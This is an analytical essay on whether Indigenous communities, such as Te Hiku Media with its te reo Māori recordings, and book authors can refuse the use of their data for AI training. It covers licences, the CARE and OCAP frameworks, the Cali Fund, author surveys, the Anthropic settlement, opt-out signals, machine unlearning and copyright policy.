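The team got round this by writing sentences that covered the sounds of te reo and asking people to read them aloud. Each recording then came with its transcript, and learners who could not yet transcribe an elder's speech could still contribute. In 2018 Te Hiku turned the reading into a competition, with a $5,000 prize for the community group that sent in the most recordings. Canoe-racing teams and dance troupes joined in. Within ten days about 2,500 people had made some 200,000 recordings, totalling 310 hours of speech.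 One teacher, Te Mihinga Komene, read 4,000 phrases.

Te Hiku used 310 hours of recordings to adapt an open-source model from the Mozilla Foundation, and its first speech recogniser was 86% accurate. English systems of the time typically learned from thousands of hours of speech, but 310 were enough because te reo shares an alphabet and many sounds with English. The team then built a public transcription tool, software that corrects learners' pronunciation, and a synthetic Māori voice that it did not consider good enough to release. Jason Edward Lewis, who co-organises the Indigenous AI Network, says most other Indigenous communities are too small to repeat this. Caroline and Michael Running Wolf are trying to do something similar for Makah, a language of the Pacific Northwest coast with about a dozen speakers left.

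### Guardians instead of owners

Other organisations wanted recordings of te reo. Lionbridge, an American translation company, offered speakers US$45 an hour. At that rate, 310 hours would have cost about US$14,000, a small sum for a company of that size. Te Hiku rejected the offer and campaigned against it. Duolingo also approached Māori speakers, and Jones objected that the people who had beaten the language out of Māori mouths would now sell it back to them as a service. Mahelona compared this to taking Māori land and selling it back.

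Part of that complaint is that the profits would go abroad, which a company could in principle answer by sharing revenue. The rest is about who decides. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* explains this second part through kaitiakitanga, usually translated as guardianship, from *tiaki*, to care for or watch over. The article draws on the anthropologist Merata Kawharu, who describes guardianship as a set of relationships running from gods and ancestors to the living, who inherit both rights and duties.

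Te Hiku sees itself as a guardian that holds the recordings for others, some of whom are dead or not yet born, and believes it has no right to sell them at any price. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, it acts as if an inalienability rule covered the archive. The station adopted this rule itself, and a future management could drop it. But Komene says that people trusted Te Hiku with their voices because it promised to look after the recordings and leave ownership with the speakers, so selling them would also break a promise to about 2,500 people.

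Te Hiku warns that when Indigenous people withhold knowledge to keep outsiders from exploiting it, they may also keep it from their own descendants. In its view, data are a living treasure that guardians should let people use in suitable ways, and they do no good if they are only preserved.

The station tried to turn these ideas into terms of use in its Kaitiakitanga licence. An organisation may use the data if it agrees to respect Māori values, stays within what the speakers consented to and passes any benefits back to Māori. It may not resell the recordings. The licence also covers tools built from the data, so a developer cannot escape the terms by training a model and deleting the audio.

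Te Hiku staff decide on each request for the recordings according to tikanga, or Māori custom, rather than releasing them as open data. An applicant who accepts the written terms may still be refused. The station has also let some data scientists go because, Jones says, they only wanted access to the data.

Software developers might object that Te Hiku built its first recogniser on Mozilla's open model, so it takes from a common pool without adding to it. The station answers that most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open source, so free release would help others more than them. That is a good reason not to give the recordings to large companies, which have the most computing power. It is a weaker reason to refuse a small university group, though the licence leaves Te Hiku free to grant one access.

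The licence has practical weaknesses, and Te Hiku's refusals have worked mainly because it keeps the files itself. Te Hiku calls it a "living license" that will change as the station sees fit, which may put off partners who want fixed terms. By 2022 no other organisation had used it, and Pulitzer Center reported doubts about whether Te Hiku could enforce it. The licence also binds only those who accept it, so Te Hiku would have to rely on ordinary copyright and privacy law against anyone who got the recordings another way.

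### Which principles include a power to refuse

Te Hiku's approach is an example of Indigenous data sovereignty, the claim that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern data about them, their lands and their culture. Tahu Kukutai, a co-founder of the Māori data sovereignty network Te Mana Raraunga, says Māori have reason to want this control because British officials once used census counts of the tribes to track the progress of assimilation.

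| Framework | Who it is for | What it asks for | Does it include a power to refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE principles (Global Indigenous Data Alliance, 2019) | Indigenous peoples everywhere | Collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics | Yes, under authority to control |
| Te Mana Raraunga's charter | Māori | Māori rights in data, safeguards, good-quality data, a role in governance, Māori-run infrastructure, and Māori digital businesses | Only by implication |
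| OCAP principles | First Nations in Canada | Ownership, control, access and possession | Yes, under control and access, with possession to back it up |

The CARE principles respond to an older set called FAIR, which encourages scientists to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR doesn't address whether the people described by the data want it shared. CARE's principle of collective benefit would not by itself let anyone refuse, since a company could meet it by paying royalties. Its principle of authority to control does, because it includes a people's right to free, prior and informed consent when others collect and use its data. The charter gives a weaker basis for refusal because it supports Māori involvement in governing data collections, and Māori committee members can be outvoted.

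OCAP, which First Nations developed in the late 1990s for health surveys, separates four powers that people often confuse: ownership, control, access and possession. A First Nation owns its information collectively, as a person owns her personal details. It controls research from start to finish, can see data about itself wherever they are held, and decides who else may see them. Possession means physically holding the data, which makes the other three powers easier to enforce. It is the most useful of the four to Te Hiku, because a company that wants the station's recordings has to ask for them.

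None of these frameworks is law in itself. Te Hiku also cites article 31 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which recognises a right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" cultural heritage, including oral traditions. The Declaration, which New Zealand endorsed in 2010, is not binding either. A people can use such principles to argue for control, but cannot enforce it unless a government, funder or company adopts them.

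Sympathetic researchers can still disagree about what the principles require. For *IKTRACE*, Azin, Caudill and colleagues (2026) worked with Inuit partners on software that finds Indigenous knowledge in 417 documents about the Canadian Arctic. The partners said that data sovereignty extends to language, including credit for an elder who coins a new word in Inuinnaqtun, an endangered dialect. The team followed the OCAP principles but ran the documents through outside companies' closed AI models, which it considered acceptable because the documents were already public. A stricter reader could object that the people who shared the knowledge may never have agreed to its publication.

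### Speech taken from the web

Te Hiku makes a similar objection to Whisper, a speech recognition system that OpenAI released in September 2022. Chandran (2023), in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*, reports that OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of te reo Māori, more than four times what Te Hiku collected in its competition. The true amount of te reo Māori may be smaller, because OpenAI sorted the audio by language using software that it acknowledged had mistaken a good deal of English for Welsh.

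Lionbridge had at least made people an offer they could turn down. OpenAI did not need to make an offer, because other people had already put the audio online. Even a speaker who refused every company might have appeared on a broadcast that somebody later posted. An opt-out would do little for her, because she may not know where her recordings are. OpenAI also let anyone download Whisper, so it could not recall the copies even if it changed its mind.

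The te reo audio made up about 0.2% of Whisper's training data. OpenAI could have left it out with almost no effect on Whisper's performance in other languages, so this is a clear example of a separable use, though Whisper would then have handled te reo worse or not at all. OpenAI's strongest defence would be that many te reo speakers want software that understands them. That may well be true, but it is a reason to ask Māori organisations for recordings, which OpenAI could have done before training the model.

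Material is easier to remove from a dataset than from a trained model. Azin and colleagues mention the Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which has strict rules against data mining and once demanded that AI repositories delete data taken from it.

Refusals may backfire by making AI models worse at te reo. If the most careful holders of te reo recordings refuse while developers keep scraping the web, the developers' models will learn the language from whatever is online, including mistakes. Jones complained that developers scrape data with little regard for bias. A company that wants an accurate model has a practical reason to accept terms like Te Hiku's, but it may not care much about accuracy in a language with few customers.

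### Who can speak for te reo

Not all Māori experts took Te Hiku's side against Lionbridge. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori ethicist, noted that the station had a conflict of interest, since it was building the same kind of product as the company it criticised. Taiuru's blog post *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?* also praises Te Hiku's work and says that both organisations were helping to revive the language. Taiuru thought that Lionbridge met at most one of ten criteria for digital colonisation, which concerns people who digitise a community's material without explaining the risks, and that Te Hiku arguably met it too.

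Te Hiku has a conflict of interest, because a station that holds the best collection of te reo speech gains if nobody else can build one. It could have a commercial reason to oppose Lionbridge and still be right that Māori should control the recordings. But the conflict means that nobody should treat its opposition as proof of what Māori in general want.

Taiuru goes further in the post, arguing that automated voice recognition of te reo is a form of colonisation even when Māori do it. He tells the story of Māui, who trapped his aunt's voice in a calabash and used it to call the wind after she had refused to help him, as a warning about machines that use people's voices against their will. Yet he also argues that te reo belongs to no single person or tribe, nor even to Māori as a whole, and that everyone should use it. These claims are hard to reconcile unless Taiuru means that people may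 share a language freely but not a voice. By 2023 he was telling Chandran that Indigenous peoples would be "re-colonised" if they did not control their own data.

Te Hiku has good authority over its archive. The five tribes own the station, elders passed the resolutions that set its digital strategy at a meeting in May 2013, and the speakers in the archive are mostly local. Te Hiku has much less authority over te reo as a whole. New Zealand has many other tribes, some te reo speakers are not Māori, and about 186,000 people reported in the 2018 census that they could hold a conversation in the language. The 2,500 people who joined the competition equal a little over 1% of that number, and because they volunteered for Te Hiku's project, they probably trusted it more than most speakers do.

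Even within the five tribes, the 84% who live elsewhere may want different things from those who live near Kaitaia. Someone learning te reo from an app in Auckland has more to gain from a phone that understands it than someone who lives near the station. Kevin Scannell, a computer scientist who works on reviving Irish, points out that a website that reads text aloud is useful, but not the same as having the technology on everybody's phone. If Te Hiku refused every large company, much of the loss would fall on learners far from home.

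Who should decide probably depends on what a company wants to use. If it wants a recording of one person's voice, that person should decide. A speaker who took Lionbridge's US$45 was making a choice about her own voice, and Te Hiku could try to dissuade her but had no right to stop her. If the company wants the archive, the tribes should decide through the station, within the limits of what the speakers agreed to. Nobody should have the power to stop other people from speaking, teaching or studying te reo itself.

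Some recordings are hard to place in these categories. A prayer or a family history may belong to a whole group even if one person recites it, and when a dialect has only a few speakers left, one recording can reveal a lot about all of them. In those cases a company should ask both the speaker and her community for permission, much as the tribal review boards require for genetic research.

### Control, not the technology

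Jones told Chandran that AI tools could "absolutely assist" in reviving Indigenous languages, and that it was up to Māori to decide whether Siri, Apple's voice assistant, should speak theirs. Te Hiku shares its tools with other organisations through Papa Reo, a language platform with government funding. A company that makes an app for te reo learners uses the tools. A researcher in the Cook Islands, whose language is related to te reo, started from Te Hiku's data and reached about 70% accuracy with only tens of hours of local speech.

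Jones and Mahelona also accept that they will one day have to work with large technology companies if they want te reo on ordinary phones. They drew up their licence partly to prepare for this. Te Hiku therefore refuses to sell the data at any price, but it might allow their use under an agreement that left the decisions with Māori.

Similar arguments continued through 2026. In June, *Digital Colonisation 2.0* (Husband, 2026) reported warnings from Māori experts that AI could become a new form of colonisation without stronger protections. In August, *Māori-Led AI* (Tukaki, 2026) described a partnership intended to build AI around tikanga. In October, the technology leader Dan Te Whenua Walker argued that Māori should help shape AI instead of merely consuming it, according to *Who Owns the Future?* (Tukaki, 2026). Researchers at the United Nations University called for Indigenous peoples generally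 to have real authority over how developers use their data and languages (Park, 2026, *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples*).

*Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) describes a workshop on taking back control of data, led in late November by the Māori technologist Amber Craig. Craig fears that companies will use Māori data to sell people answers about their own knowledge and genealogy. At Papawai Marae, a Māori community centre in the Wairarapa region, she and others are considering how to recover data about their land and water and store them there. This would be useful, but an institution that returns data can keep a copy, whereas ASU no longer had the Havasupai blood once it gave the vials back. Repatriation therefore gives a community access to its information, but it takes control away from others only if they delete their copies.

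### Payment without a right to refuse: the Cali Fund

Governments have taken a very different approach to genetic data from plants, animals and microbes. Scientists have put the genetic sequences of many species into open databases, and Mongabay's *We are walking a long path* (2024) reports that drug, biotechnology and cosmetics companies have used them for free. Many of the species come from poorer countries and places where Indigenous peoples live. At a 2024 conference in Cali, Colombia, member countries of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity agreed on a fund through which companies could share what they earn from such data. The fund launched in Rome in February 2025, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *The Cali Fund launches in the margins of the resumed session* (2025).

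Companies above a certain size should pay either 0.1% of their revenue or 1% of their profits each year, according to IDDRI, a French policy institute. Paying on revenue costs less when profits exceed 10% of revenue. A company with $10 billion in revenue and $2 billion in profit would owe $10 million on revenue or $20 million on profit, so it would presumably choose to pay on revenue. Consistent with this, Makowska and Curran (2026) found that most eligible drug companies would pay on revenue. Half of the proceeds should go to Indigenous peoples and local communities, according to Spring and Griffin in *UN nature summit agrees on payments for use of genetic information*.

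Almost nobody has paid into the Cali Fund. Carbon Brief's *Revealed* explains that the word "should" leaves contributions voluntary, and that the drug company AstraZeneca did not take up a British government offer connected with the fund. The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *The Cali Fund Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026) records one contribution by the end of 2025, of US$1,000 from the start-up TierraViva AI. The fund earned $7 in interest, paid $10 in fees and distributed no money. The convention's secretariat congratulated TierraViva on being the first company to contribute, according to Carbon Brief's *Cali Fund aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation*. Inf'OGM, a campaigning outlet, called the payment more symbolic than financial in *The Cali Fund one year on*.

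Governments met again in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026, where they could revise the rules on contributions to the fund and on how its money is shared. As the meeting closed, the fund was still "nearly empty", according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). The secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity announced nearly $2 billion in other new money for nature in *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). It also announced operating rules for a permanent body on Indigenous peoples and local communities, which should give them a stronger voice in the convention's work but no power to withhold genetic data.

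Even if companies paid, the money might not reach the people with the strongest claim. Makowska and Curran calculate that a formula favouring the places where genetic data originate would send nearly half of the total to wealthy research economies and 6.4% to African states. These shares depend heavily on technical choices in the formula, and a forest community is unlikely to have any say in those choices.

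*Unlocking innovative potential and sharing value* (2026), a guide from the secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, presents the fund as a fair and transparent way for companies to share benefits. For people who want a share, that would be better than nothing. But under the fund companies can use the data without anyone's permission, as they could under a liability rule, except that they don't have to pay. A people that regards a plant as sacred and wants no company to use the plant's genome gets neither a veto nor a guaranteed payment. Its best chance to refuse comes earlier, when a collector asks for the plant, because the convention lets countries require permission for physical samples, and some countries also require the local community's consent. Once the sequence is in an open database, a company on another continent can download it without knowing that anyone objected.

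## Authors who will not license their books for AI training

Authors found out that AI developers were using copies of their books that other people had put online, much as a people might find out that a company had downloaded the genome of a sacred plant. Books3, a dataset of pirated books, included works by several Australian writers, and Meta trained its Llama models on it without asking or paying them. *Australian Authors' Sentiment on Generative AI* (Liang, Barrington et al., 2025) quotes the novelist Richard Flanagan, who called this "the biggest act of copyright theft in history".

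Unlike the Sioux or Te Hiku Media, authors normally sell rights to their work. They license books for printing, translation and film, so an author who refuses to license one for AI training must object to that use in particular. Researchers have asked authors whether payment would change their minds, and authors have also received two actual offers of money, one from a publisher and one in the settlement of a lawsuit.

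### What authors say in surveys

Liang and her colleagues at Macquarie University surveyed 419 members of the Australian Society of Authors, which represents writers and illustrators, in November and December 2024. 79% said they would not allow their existing works to be used to train generative AI, whether or not they were paid, and 77% said the same about future works.

That leaves about 88 people who would allow the use of existing works, and 76% of them expected money, so the prices come from fewer than 70 people. Half of them would have accepted less than A$1,000 per work, 35% wanted between A$1,000 and A$10,000, 10% wanted between A$10,000 and A$100,000, and 4% wanted more. The prices for future works were similar.

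The survey probably overstates how common refusal is among Australian authors. The society encouraged its members to respond, and those who felt strongly about AI were presumably the most likely to do so. More than a quarter of respondents were 65 or older, and only 10% were under 35. Respondents gave up no money by refusing, and they didn't know which company would use their work or for what. But a later survey might have found more refusals, because Australian authors learned in 2025, after this survey, that Meta had also used LibGen, a much larger pirate library.

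Liang and colleagues argue that authors who cared only about money would have been more willing to license old works, or to accept if the payment was high enough. The surveyed authors were not, so the researchers conclude that ethics matters as well as income. This is suggestive, but an author who fears competition from AI has the same reason to withhold an old book as a new one, and 70% of respondents thought it at least possible that AI would threaten their current income. A fee for one book would not make up for a lost career. The novelist Laura Jean McKay compared a request to license her work to being asked to sign "our own death warrant". Someone who refuses for that reason would accept a high enough payment, but no company is likely to offer it. The 79% must include people like this as well as people who would refuse any sum, and the survey cannot separate them.

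Many British writers, by contrast, seem willing to license their work for AI training if they are paid. In 2024 the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), which collects fees for writers when people photocopy or otherwise reuse their work, surveyed its members and received more than 13,500 responses. Of these, 91% thought developers should ask permission, 96% wanted payment, and 81% said they would join a collective licence for AI training if ALCS could secure payment where licensing each work separately was not practical. Under a collective licence, one organisation grants permission for many authors' works at once and shares out the fees.

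The Australian researchers asked authors whether they would allow a use, while ALCS described to its members a situation in which they would be paid and individual deals were unrealistic. Many people would refuse a use if they could stop it, but would want a share of the money if they thought it would happen anyway. ALCS members had also joined an organisation that licenses their work collectively, so they may be more comfortable with collective licensing than other writers.

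For the Cambridge study *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (2025), Clementine Collett surveyed 258 published novelists, as well as literary agents and publishers. Of the novelists, 93% said they would probably or definitely opt out if the law let developers use books unless authors objected. Yet when asked how licensing should work, almost half chose a collective scheme run by a writers' union or society. Some of the novelists who would opt out evidently meant to use their refusal to bargain for better terms, so even a very high opt-out rate would not show that most novelists would refuse on any terms.

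### Why writers object

Gero, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Writers’ Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models*, interviewed 33 writers in the United States and Canada for about an hour each. They sought a varied group, including writers who use AI in their own work, so the interviews show what kinds of objection exist but not how common each one is.

Most of the objections concerned respect, and professional writers were the most likely to say that developers should show it by paying. A romance novelist said that writing was a job and had to pay the bills. But the writers recognised that each book contributes very little. Gero and colleagues note that OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model, on 700 gigabytes of text, and a book of 100,000 words takes up less than a millionth of that. A fair share of the revenue might be pennies. One writer did not want a cheque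 for 23 cents, and another said that so small a sum would not count as compensation. Residents of Wolfenschiessen who had been willing to help seem to have disliked being paid for it, whereas these writers wanted payment but would have taken a tiny one to mean that their work was worth almost nothing.

Other writers cared more about control. One poet would have been more interested in taking part if developers had explained what the project was for. A fantasy novelist would have considered taking part if nobody could use the model to write competing novels, but thought that impossible to enforce. Several would have been happy to contribute to a model that taught people to read. Like Te Hiku Media, these writers might agree if they approved of the use and the terms. Gero and colleagues conclude that writers worry more about the power of the companies than about the technology.

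A larger fee or a credit would not resolve some of the objections. Many of the writers said that they write for people, and one was unwilling to put even a small piece of work "into the algorithm". An essayist who had written throughout a gender transition was content for readers to find the old essays online, with their dates and context, but feared that a model would remove the context and that people would use the result against the essayist's community. The same writer described a colleague whose book included accounts of assault, and said that having those words live on in a model was a kind of haunting.

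Other writers wanted to be included. One novelist was delighted to have influenced how a machine thinks, and some writers from racial groups that are rare in training data wanted models to learn from people like them. An author's refusal does not give her a say over these writers' books.

### A publisher's offer of $2,500

In November 2024 the publisher HarperCollins asked some authors for permission to license older non-fiction books to a technology company for AI training. The company, which HarperCollins didn't name, would pay $5,000 per book for a three-year licence, split equally between author and publisher. The contract limited how much of a book the model could reproduce, and the company could use a book only if its author agreed. The Authors Guild, the largest American writers' organisation, approved of asking authors but thought the publisher's half was far too much.

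Daniel Kibblesmith, a comedy writer who had published a picture book with HarperCollins, posted the offer online and called it "abominable". He told The A.V. Club that he would probably accept for a billion dollars, or for enough money that he would never have to work again, since he thought the technology was meant to replace people like him.

He was not just holding out for a better offer. A billion dollars was a joke and a way of saying no, as the $70 million that Sioux leaders asked for the Black Hills may have been. But part of his objection seems to have been economic, because his second figure was enough money to retire on, and someone who objected to the use itself would not expect that to make it acceptable. His reasons made no practical difference to HarperCollins, which had asked for permission and could leave his book out.

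HarperCollins did not say how many authors accepted, but the Australian prices allow a rough guess. At the exchange rate of the time, $2,500 was about A$3,800, enough for the half of the priced group who wanted less than A$1,000 and for some of those who wanted between A$1,000 and A$10,000. Together with the people who would have allowed the use without expecting money, they make up between 13% and 19% of the Australian respondents. The real figure could be quite different, since real money is more tempting than a hypothetical sum, but having to sign a contract may put some people off.

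### The Anthropic settlement

The second offer came after the books had been copied. In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, over its use of their books. The next year a federal judge ruled that training AI on books was fair use, which in American copyright law permits some copying without permission. The judge also ruled that Anthropic had no right to build a library out of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, and ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that a judge gave final approval in July 2026.

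The settlement covers books that Anthropic downloaded from two pirate libraries and whose owners had registered them with the US Copyright Office in time. Rightsholders claimed payment for 440,490 of the 482,460 works, or 91.3%, according to the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Only 350 valid opt-out requests arrived on time, covering 1,802 works, or 0.37%.

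The Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) works out what each book would earn. The lawyers had asked for about $208.6 million in fees and costs, so the calculation is

($1,500,000,000 − $208,649,950) / 440,490 = $2,931 per work.

Under the default split with a publisher, the author receives about $1,466 of this. The final amount should be somewhat higher, because the fund earns interest and the judge awarded the lawyers less than they had asked for. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first payments, about 70% of each award, were expected to go out in the week of 23 November 2026.

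People claimed the money for 91% of the books, which can be consistent with 79% of authors refusing to license their books at any price, because a publisher could file a claim and the author would then receive a share without having done anything. By 19 March, rightsholders had claimed 264,809 works, and they claimed about 176,000 more in the eleven days before the deadline. The Authors Guild had been urging authors to file, but some of the rush probably came from publishers filing for long lists of titles.

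Filing a claim also didn't license anything. The settlement released Anthropic from claims over copying before 25 August 2025, and authors kept the right to sue over anything the company did later or anything its models produce. In Radin's terms, the payment was redress for a past wrong. An author who would never sell permission for AI training can accept the payment without contradiction, as Havasupai members accepted money from Arizona State University without agreeing to more research on their blood.

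In fact, if Australian attitudes were typical of the authors in the settlement, many refusers must have been paid. Suppose that the authors of 79% of the works would refuse to license them. Since somebody claimed 91.3% of the works, the two groups must overlap by at least

79% + 91.3% − 100% = 70.3%.

On this assumption, at least seven books in ten had both an author who would refuse to license it and a claim for payment. The estimate is crude, because the survey counted people and the court counted works, and the two groups of authors mostly come from different countries. But it shows that both percentages can be right.

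The 350 who opted out of the settlement were not necessarily the people who cared most. Opting out preserved their right to sue Anthropic separately, and American law allows up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, so some may have left because they wanted more money. In December 2025 the journalist John Carreyrou and five other writers sued Anthropic and several other AI companies, arguing that such settlements paid too little. For someone who wanted the models deleted, turning down the money achieved nothing beyond the refusal itself.

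The settlement is still some evidence about what authors want. Authors who thought any money from an AI company was tainted could have opted out, and hardly any did. Ginges and colleagues found that adding money to a peace deal made moral absolutists angrier, but few authors seem to have felt that way about this payment. They mostly objected to giving permission and did not mind being paid for having been wronged.

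The figures also suggest that opt-outs catch few of the people who object. The settlement administrator's letters and emails reached 506,194 potential claimants, covering 99.5% of the works, whereas developers who collect text from the web do not write to anyone. Even with those notices, nobody claimed or excluded some 40,000 works, and their owners lost the right to sue over the past copying without receiving anything. The judge accepted only two late requests to opt out. One came from Esquivel, a Spanish-speaking author in Mexico who could not understand the notice and had suffered a stroke. The other came from her nephew and co-author, who had never received a notice. The judge refused an entertainment lawyer's request, which arrived months late, because the administrator had written to him three times.

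### How the court answered people who wanted something else

The court received 54 objections or comments, many saying that the payment was too low. Others asked for things that money could not provide. One objector wanted the judge to send the case to trial. The judge replied, quoting an earlier case, that a settlement can go ahead even if class members "evaluate the risks differently". In that reply, the judge treated the wish for a trial as a bet on a bigger award. It may have been one, but people also want trials so that a court will say publicly who was in the wrong, which a settlement doesn't do.

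Another objector asked the court to order Anthropic to delete its AI models, and a third asked for an end to training on scanned books. The judge overruled both objections because they went beyond the settlement and its available remedies. There were also substantive reasons to overrule them, since Anthropic stated that none of its commercially released models had been trained on the pirated files, and the earlier ruling had found that training itself was lawful. The settlement does require the company to destroy the pirated copies.

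The objectors could therefore get rid of the files but could not stop their books from being used for training. Under the earlier ruling, a company may buy a printed copy of a book, scan it and train on the scan, even if the author has publicly refused. That ruling came from one trial judge, and the case settled before any appeals court reviewed it, so other American courts may decide differently. Where it holds, refusing to license a book for training gives the author no additional control over that use.

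### What a refusal can do before training

An author's refusal has the most effect before a developer trains a model, when the developer can easily leave her book out and still use the rest of the data. One book is such a small part of that data that its absence would make no noticeable difference. Because the developer doesn't need her book, refusing gives her no power to demand a very high price.

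If four authors in five refused, developers would lose most recent books, and their models would probably write less well and know less about recent literature. Gero and colleagues cite experiments in which book-length writing was among the most valuable kinds of training data. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, warns that countries with restrictive rules will not be able to develop models that understand their own culture. This is a real loss, but it does not seem large enough to override the refusals. Developers would still have books whose copyright has expired and books by willing authors, and they could raise their offers to win over authors who are waiting for a better one. If so many authors refuse that a model is worse, that is mostly a sign that the offer is poor.

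An author who has to opt out must signal her refusal in a form that the developer's software will recognise. The most common signal is robots.txt, a small text file on a website that tells crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, which parts of the site to leave alone. It works poorly for authors for several reasons:

- It belongs to the website. An author can't change the file on a bookseller's or magazine's site, and a pirate library has no interest in protecting her.
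- It usually lists crawlers by name, so a new crawler may not appear on the list.
- Crawlers can ignore it.
- It has no effect on copies that developers collected before the file changed.

Bundling different uses of a page can force a site to choose between refusing AI and staying visible in search. Google's AI search features draw on the pages that its search engine collects, so a publisher that blocked the search crawler to avoid them would disappear from search results. In June 2026 the British competition regulator ordered Google to let publishers opt out of these features, as Southern (2026) reports in *Google Must Let Websites Opt Out Of AI Search Features In UK*. The order covers search, not model training, but it shows that a regulator can separate uses that a company has bundled.

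A better signal would apply to every copy of a book, so an author would need to refuse only once. It could be a label inside the file or an entry in a public register that developers must check. But a pirate can remove a label, and a register works only if developers can match a scanned text to its entry. Standards bodies have been working on a common vocabulary for such signals, but developers do not yet all follow a single one.

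### What a refusal can do after training

Deleting a book from a developer's files does not change a model already trained on it. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, a little at a time in response to all of the text, so no particular set of weights contains a particular book. The only certain way to remove a book's influence is to train the model again without it. For a large model this costs many millions of dollars, and no company would do it for one author. But companies train new models all the time, so a developer can still respect a refusal that comes after training by leaving the book out of the next model, although people will go on using the old one.

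Regulators sometimes order companies to delete models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete face recognition algorithms it had developed with users' photos without proper consent. Deletion is easier to order when one company has misused its own customers' data than when millions of people use a model and one author among hundreds of thousands objects.

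Machine unlearning aims to remove a book's influence from a model with less computation than retraining from scratch. In one method, which must be planned before training, the developer splits the training data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. If an author then refuses, the developer retrains only the model that used her book, which takes about a twentieth of the computation. This removes the book's influence completely, but language models learn much better from all of the data together, so developers don't build them this way.

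The other methods alter a finished model, usually by training it a little more so that it gets worse at predicting the unwanted text but not at other tasks. In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft did this to make a small Llama model forget J. K. Rowling's novels. Afterwards, the model's answers showed little knowledge of Harry Potter, and it did about as well as before on general tests.

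Later tests were less encouraging. In *MUSE* (2024), Shi, Lee and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on models that had learned news articles or the Harry Potter books. Most stopped the models from reciting the text, but all except one left statistical traces that could reveal whether a text had been in the training data, and many made the models worse in general. The methods also worked poorly on large amounts of material and on successive requests, both of which a developer would face if thousands of authors refused. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities left it with about 21% of the knowledge it was supposed to forget. Storing the weights less precisely, a routine step that makes models cheaper to run, raised this to about 83%, so the methods had mostly hidden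 the knowledge rather than removed it.

These tests used small models and are two years old, so newer methods may do better. Even a perfect method might not satisfy every author who refuses. It would satisfy an author who worries that people will use the model to imitate her, but one who did not want to take part in building the model at all would still have taken part.

If a trained model is itself a copy of the works it learned from, distributing it may infringe copyright, and an author's refusal has some legal force after training. In 2025 the English High Court decided that Stability AI's image generator was not an infringing copy of photographs owned by the agency Getty Images, because it did not store them. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. The same month, an adviser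 to the European Union's highest court suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives responses that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. Biga argues that protection against infringing responses makes it less important to control what goes into training. That protection helps authors whose sentences come out of a chatbot, but not those who object to the training itself.

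### Copyright policy in late 2026

Governments are choosing between rules that differ greatly in how they treat authors who refuse. The table shows how each rule would treat an author who says nothing and one who refuses.

| Rule | If the author says nothing | If the author refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Licence required | The developer may not use the book | The developer may not use the book |
| Exception with opt-out | The developer may use it for free | The developer may not use it, if the refusal takes the right form |
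| Extended collective licence | A collecting society licenses it, even if the author is not a member | She can usually withdraw the book |
| Statutory licence | The developer may use it and pays a set fee | The developer may use it and pays a set fee |
| Fair use, as in the ruling against Anthropic | The developer may use a copy it has bought | The developer may use a copy it has bought |

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them, unless the rightsholder has opted out. For works online, the opt-out should be machine-readable. Universities and other research organisations may do the same for scientific research even if the rightsholder objects, so European authors cannot veto every use. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs and to publish a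 summary of their training data.

People on both sides complain that the system is unclear. Biga, who supports the opt-out, writes that it needs standard reservations that everyone recognises. In *Copyright & AI*, written for a technology industry group, Wham (2026) fears that the European Commission will force developers to follow particular signals that are costly and do not work. The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, says that European experience shows opt-outs do not work in practice. Publishers and developers both stand to gain from these arguments, but they agree that the present signals are poor. An author can therefore refuse in good faith but in the wrong form.

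The British government proposed an opt-out of this kind in December 2024. Very few respondents to its consultation supported it, and musicians including Paul McCartney and Elton John campaigned against it. The House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), a letter from the chair of its culture committee, says that the government stopped treating the opt-out as its preferred option on 18 March 2026. The government has not chosen another. In August, responding to Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, it said it would not change copyright law unless it was confident that the changes would work, and that it was reviewing how creators can control their work online. In October the committee chair was still asking which minister was responsible.

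British law still lets people copy works for computer analysis without permission only for non-commercial research, so a company that trains a commercial model in Britain needs a licence. But the law does not govern training in other countries, which limits a British author's veto. Getty dropped its complaint about the training of Stability AI's model because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain.

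Australia has changed direction most sharply. In October 2025 the Attorney-General's Department ruled out an exception that would let developers use creators' work for free and without permission, and began examining paid collective licences. In July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised that no company should train AI on Australian books, music, art or news unless the artist has control, including over the price. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026) quotes this promise in a letter and accuses the government of abandoning it.

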